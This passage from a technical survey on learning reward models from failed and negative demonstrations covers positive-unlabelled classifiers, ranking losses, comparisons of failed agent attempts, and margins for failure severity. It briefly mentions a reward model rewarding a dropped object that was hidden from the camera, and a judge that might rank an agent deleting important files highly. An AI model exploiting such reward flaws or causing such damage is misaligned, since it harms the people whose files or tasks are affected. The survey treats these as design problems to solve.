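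The classifiers' outputs support the explanation. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's classifier continued to accept the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected other demonstrations by the same expert. The positive-unlabelled classifier accepted both sets throughout, and it accepted more of the policy's behaviour as the policy improved.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose $\eta$. If it is too low, the classifier rejects everything, and if it is too high, it accepts everything. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. The researchers kept $\eta$ fixed even though the true share of successes rises as the policy learns, so in practice it was a tuned hyperparameter rather than an estimate of that share.

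They also used the method to detect where a learned reward is unreliable. They treated states with a known reward as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled data, and set the reward to zero wherever the classifier rejected the state. In one case, the reward model gave high reward to an arm that had dropped the object, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. The classifier removed that reward. On lifting and stacking, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

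Tien and colleagues tried a similar safeguard, but it made performance worse. They froze their classifier before training the policy, whereas Xu and Denil kept training theirs on the policy's new behaviour. That may explain the different results, but the tasks and the form of the penalty also differed.

Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for wrong labels but not for the mix of failures. Even with the right $\eta$, it recovers the score against all failures pooled, so a rare jab can still outscore common inaction. SafeMIL, which starts from known failures instead of known successes, has the same limitation.

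### Putting failures in order

To rank one failure below another, the reward model needs information that compares them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, present LEOPARD, a method that combines pairwise preferences with ranked examples of good and bad behaviour. For each trajectory $i$, it considers a choice between $i$ and everything ranked below it. The probability of choosing $i$ is

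$$P_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{e^{\beta R_i}+\sum_{k\text{ below }i}e^{\beta R_k}},$$

where $R$ is the return under the reward model and $\beta$ here reflects how reliable the judge is. With one trajectory below $i$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss adds up $-\log P_i$ over all the trajectories that have something below them, plus a small penalty for rewards that change abruptly from step to step.

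Suppose a judge ranks a gentle feed above inaction, and inaction above a jab. With returns of 3, 0 and −2 and $\beta=1$, the probability of choosing the gentle feed from all three is 0.95, the probability of then choosing inaction over the jab is 0.88, and the loss is 0.18. Raising the jab's return to 0 increases the loss to 0.79. The researchers prove that a loss below $\log2\approx0.69$ guarantees the right order for every pair in the ranking. A loss that only compared the gentle feed with the two failures would not require inaction to rank above the jab.

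The LEOPARD paper argues for this design with an example of three behaviours, A, B and C, where A is worst and C is best. The policy starts with A and can learn C only by passing through B. The designer supplies demonstrations of B and C and ranks C higher. A simpler method might only require that the demonstrations as a group outscore the policy's behaviour. Returns of 0 for A, −2 for B and 4 for C would give that method a loss of only 0.02, because C's high return makes up for B's low one. But the policy loses reward as soon as it tries B, so it goes back to A and never discovers C. LEOPARD's loss on the same returns is 2.15, almost all of it because B scores below A.

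The researchers admit the example is a little contrived, and their B is a modest demonstration rather than a failure. The argument applies equally to near-misses. If a spoon that stops just short of the mouth scores below an arm that never moves, a policy may learn to stay still. A near-miss should therefore receive a higher reward than inaction but a lower one than success.

The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with 16 training runs each. A program supplied all the feedback. The table shows the average true return for different kinds of feedback. When the researchers combined several kinds, they used less of each, so negative demonstrations replaced some of the other feedback.

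| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and positives | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positives and negatives | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Replacing some of the positive demonstrations with negative ones clearly worsened results on the two running-robot tasks, Half Cheetah and Ant. It appeared to help only on Cliff Walking, where the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers made the negative demonstrations by training agents to minimise the true reward. These examples are as bad as possible and easy to recognise, so we can learn little from the experiment about ranked near-misses.

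LEOPARD also ranks every positive demonstration above all of the policy's behaviour, and every negative demonstration below it. As the policy improves, some of its successes become false negatives, as in VICE. An untrained policy can also be as bad as the negative demonstrations. In Cliff Walking it often walks off the cliff, so for that task the researchers had to drop the ranking of negative demonstrations below the policy's behaviour.

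### Comparing failed attempts at the same task

Failures are more informative when they come from attempts at the same task. Software agents are a natural example, because tests can show whether a bug is fixed but not how close a failed attempt came. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each reward equals the average of 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

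In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the language model being trained compare its own failed attempts. Given the correct solution and summaries of two attempts, the model picks the attempt that made more useful progress, for example by finding the right file or making a sensible edit. It also rates its preference as slight, clear or strong, which gives the comparison a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A Bradley-Terry model, fitted separately for each task, turns these comparisons into scores for the failed attempts. The method then rescales the scores to between −0.15 and 0.15 and sets those near the average to zero. Passing attempts receive 1, so they always score higher than failed ones.

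If three failed attempts receive 0.15, 0 and −0.15, the best one is 0.225 above the average of the other two and the worst is 0.225 below, so the policy can now learn from the group. For eight failures, the program makes 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 33.2%. With longer training the rate rose from 32.1% to 34.7%, and for a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the order of the failures mattered. Comparing only successful attempts gave 32.0%, and comparing both kinds gave 33.1%, no better than comparing failures alone.

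These gains are modest. Part of each could be luck, because the reported variation comes from repeated tests of the same trained models, not from repeated training. However, the method did better in every setting, including a second software benchmark, which makes this less likely.

The tests separate success from failure and the comparisons only rank failures within one task, so common failures cannot crowd out rare ones as they do in a pooled negative set. But the judge ranks progress rather than harmlessness, so an agent that deletes important files on the way to a nearly correct fix might rank highly unless the instructions mention such damage. The method also needs automatic tests, a known solution and extra compute for the comparisons. And since the judge is the policy itself, it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

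Lowering the reward for all failures equally, for instance from 0 to −10, widens the gap between success and failure but gives no information about which failures were better than others.

A negative final reward for failures may introduce a misleading order among them, because many methods discount a final reward by the number of steps that remain. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a final reward of −10 counts as −6.0 for an action ten steps before the end, and −2.1 for one thirty steps before. An action that leads to a longer failure then looks better than one that leads to a shorter failure. If failures score 0, the discount makes no difference.

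Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, instead use successes to find the useful steps in failed attempts. Their method values each situation at the average discounted outcome of all the attempts that reached it. Suppose the task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the average is 0.5 with the cabinet closed and 0.7 with it open. Opening the cabinet then counts as an improvement of 0.2, even in an attempt that fails later. The researchers report strong results compared with similar methods on two benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks carried out through text) and WebShop. PGPO requires no judge, but it works only if some attempts succeed. When all of them fail, every situation has a value of 0, so comparisons between the failed attempts are still needed to tell those attempts apart.

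### Giving each kind of failure its own score

A designer who knows what kind of failure each negative shows can keep the kinds separate in the model. Instead of one label for everything unwanted, a classifier then has one class for success and one for each kind of failure. Its output could feed into a reward such as

$$r(\tau)=P(\text{success}\mid\tau)-\sum_k c_k\,P(k\mid\tau),$$

where $c_k$ is a cost that the designer chooses for failures of kind $k$. Suppose two feeding attempts each have a 70% probability of being a success. One might instead be inaction, which costs 0.1, and the other might be a jab, which costs 5. Their rewards are 0.67 and −0.80. A classifier with a single negative class would give both 0.7. The designer should also correct for the number of recordings in each class, because the classifier otherwise assigns rare kinds a low probability.

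Separate classes also let a simple model penalise faults on opposite sides of the intended behaviour. For the vehicle that should drive at 50 km/h, let the scores be linear in the speed $v$, with 0 for "success", $0.2(35-v)$ for "too slow" and $0.2(v-65)$ for "too fast". Applying a softmax to these scores gives a 91% chance of success at 50 km/h and 5% at either 20 or 80 km/h. A single linear reward could not penalise both faults.

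The patrol robot benefits in the same way. Its score against each kind of faulty robot is a sum over turns, so a simple model can learn the two sums separately. For two left turns, the sums are −1.18 against the left-turners and 3.22 against the right-turners. The formula for a mixture combines them into −0.49, the exact score, which no single sum of turn rewards could produce. The program can combine the sums only once the route is complete, so the policy gets no reward until then.

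Labelling each kind of failure takes more work than labelling behaviour as good or bad. Low and colleagues, for example, needed almost 200,000 labelled trajectories to separate three levels of harm. A classifier with a fixed list of classes also has no class for a new kind of failure, and may label it a success.

Labels for specific qualities can be easier to collect than a complete list of failures. A network can have several output layers, called heads, that share the layers before them. One head gives a Bradley-Terry score, and each of the others predicts a measured quality such as force, spilled food or progress. Training minimises

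$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+\sum_j\lambda_j\big(h_j(\tau)-y_j\big)^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the prediction of head $j$, $y_j$ is the measured value and $\lambda_j$ sets its importance. If few pairs involve excessive force, the Bradley-Terry loss alone gives the network little reason to represent force. The force head does, and the designer can also subtract its prediction from the reward. Written reasons attached to preferences likewise tell the model more than which trajectory won.

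Different training signals can support each other. For example, comparisons improved the rankings that Robometer had learned from progress alone. But extra heads do not necessarily improve the reward. If the policy trains only on the Bradley-Terry head, that head can still score a jab too highly even when another head predicts the jab's force accurately.

A designer can instead keep a single score and require larger gaps for worse failures. This adds a margin $m_{ab}$ to the loss when trajectory $a$ beats trajectory $b$:

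$$L=-\log\sigma(r_a-r_b-m_{ab}).$$

When the preferred response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.12 without a margin. A margin of 3 raises it to 0.73, so training keeps widening the gap.

If each trajectory has a severity $c$ and the margin is $m_{ab}=c_b-c_a$, the best-fitting score is the log density ratio minus $c$. In the earlier feeding example, inaction scored −2.83 and the jab 0.00. A severity of 5 for jabs and 0 for everything else lowers the jab's score to −5.00, which correctly ranks it below inaction. The designer could get the same result by subtracting 5 from every known jab, but training with the margin may also teach the model to penalise new, unlabelled jabs.

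Margins cannot make up for a model that is too simple. In the driving example, a margin on the rare fast negatives can raise the push from each of those pairs to at most 1. Even an infinite margin would reduce the weight on speed only from 0.073 to 0.069, and the vehicle would still drive as fast as it could.
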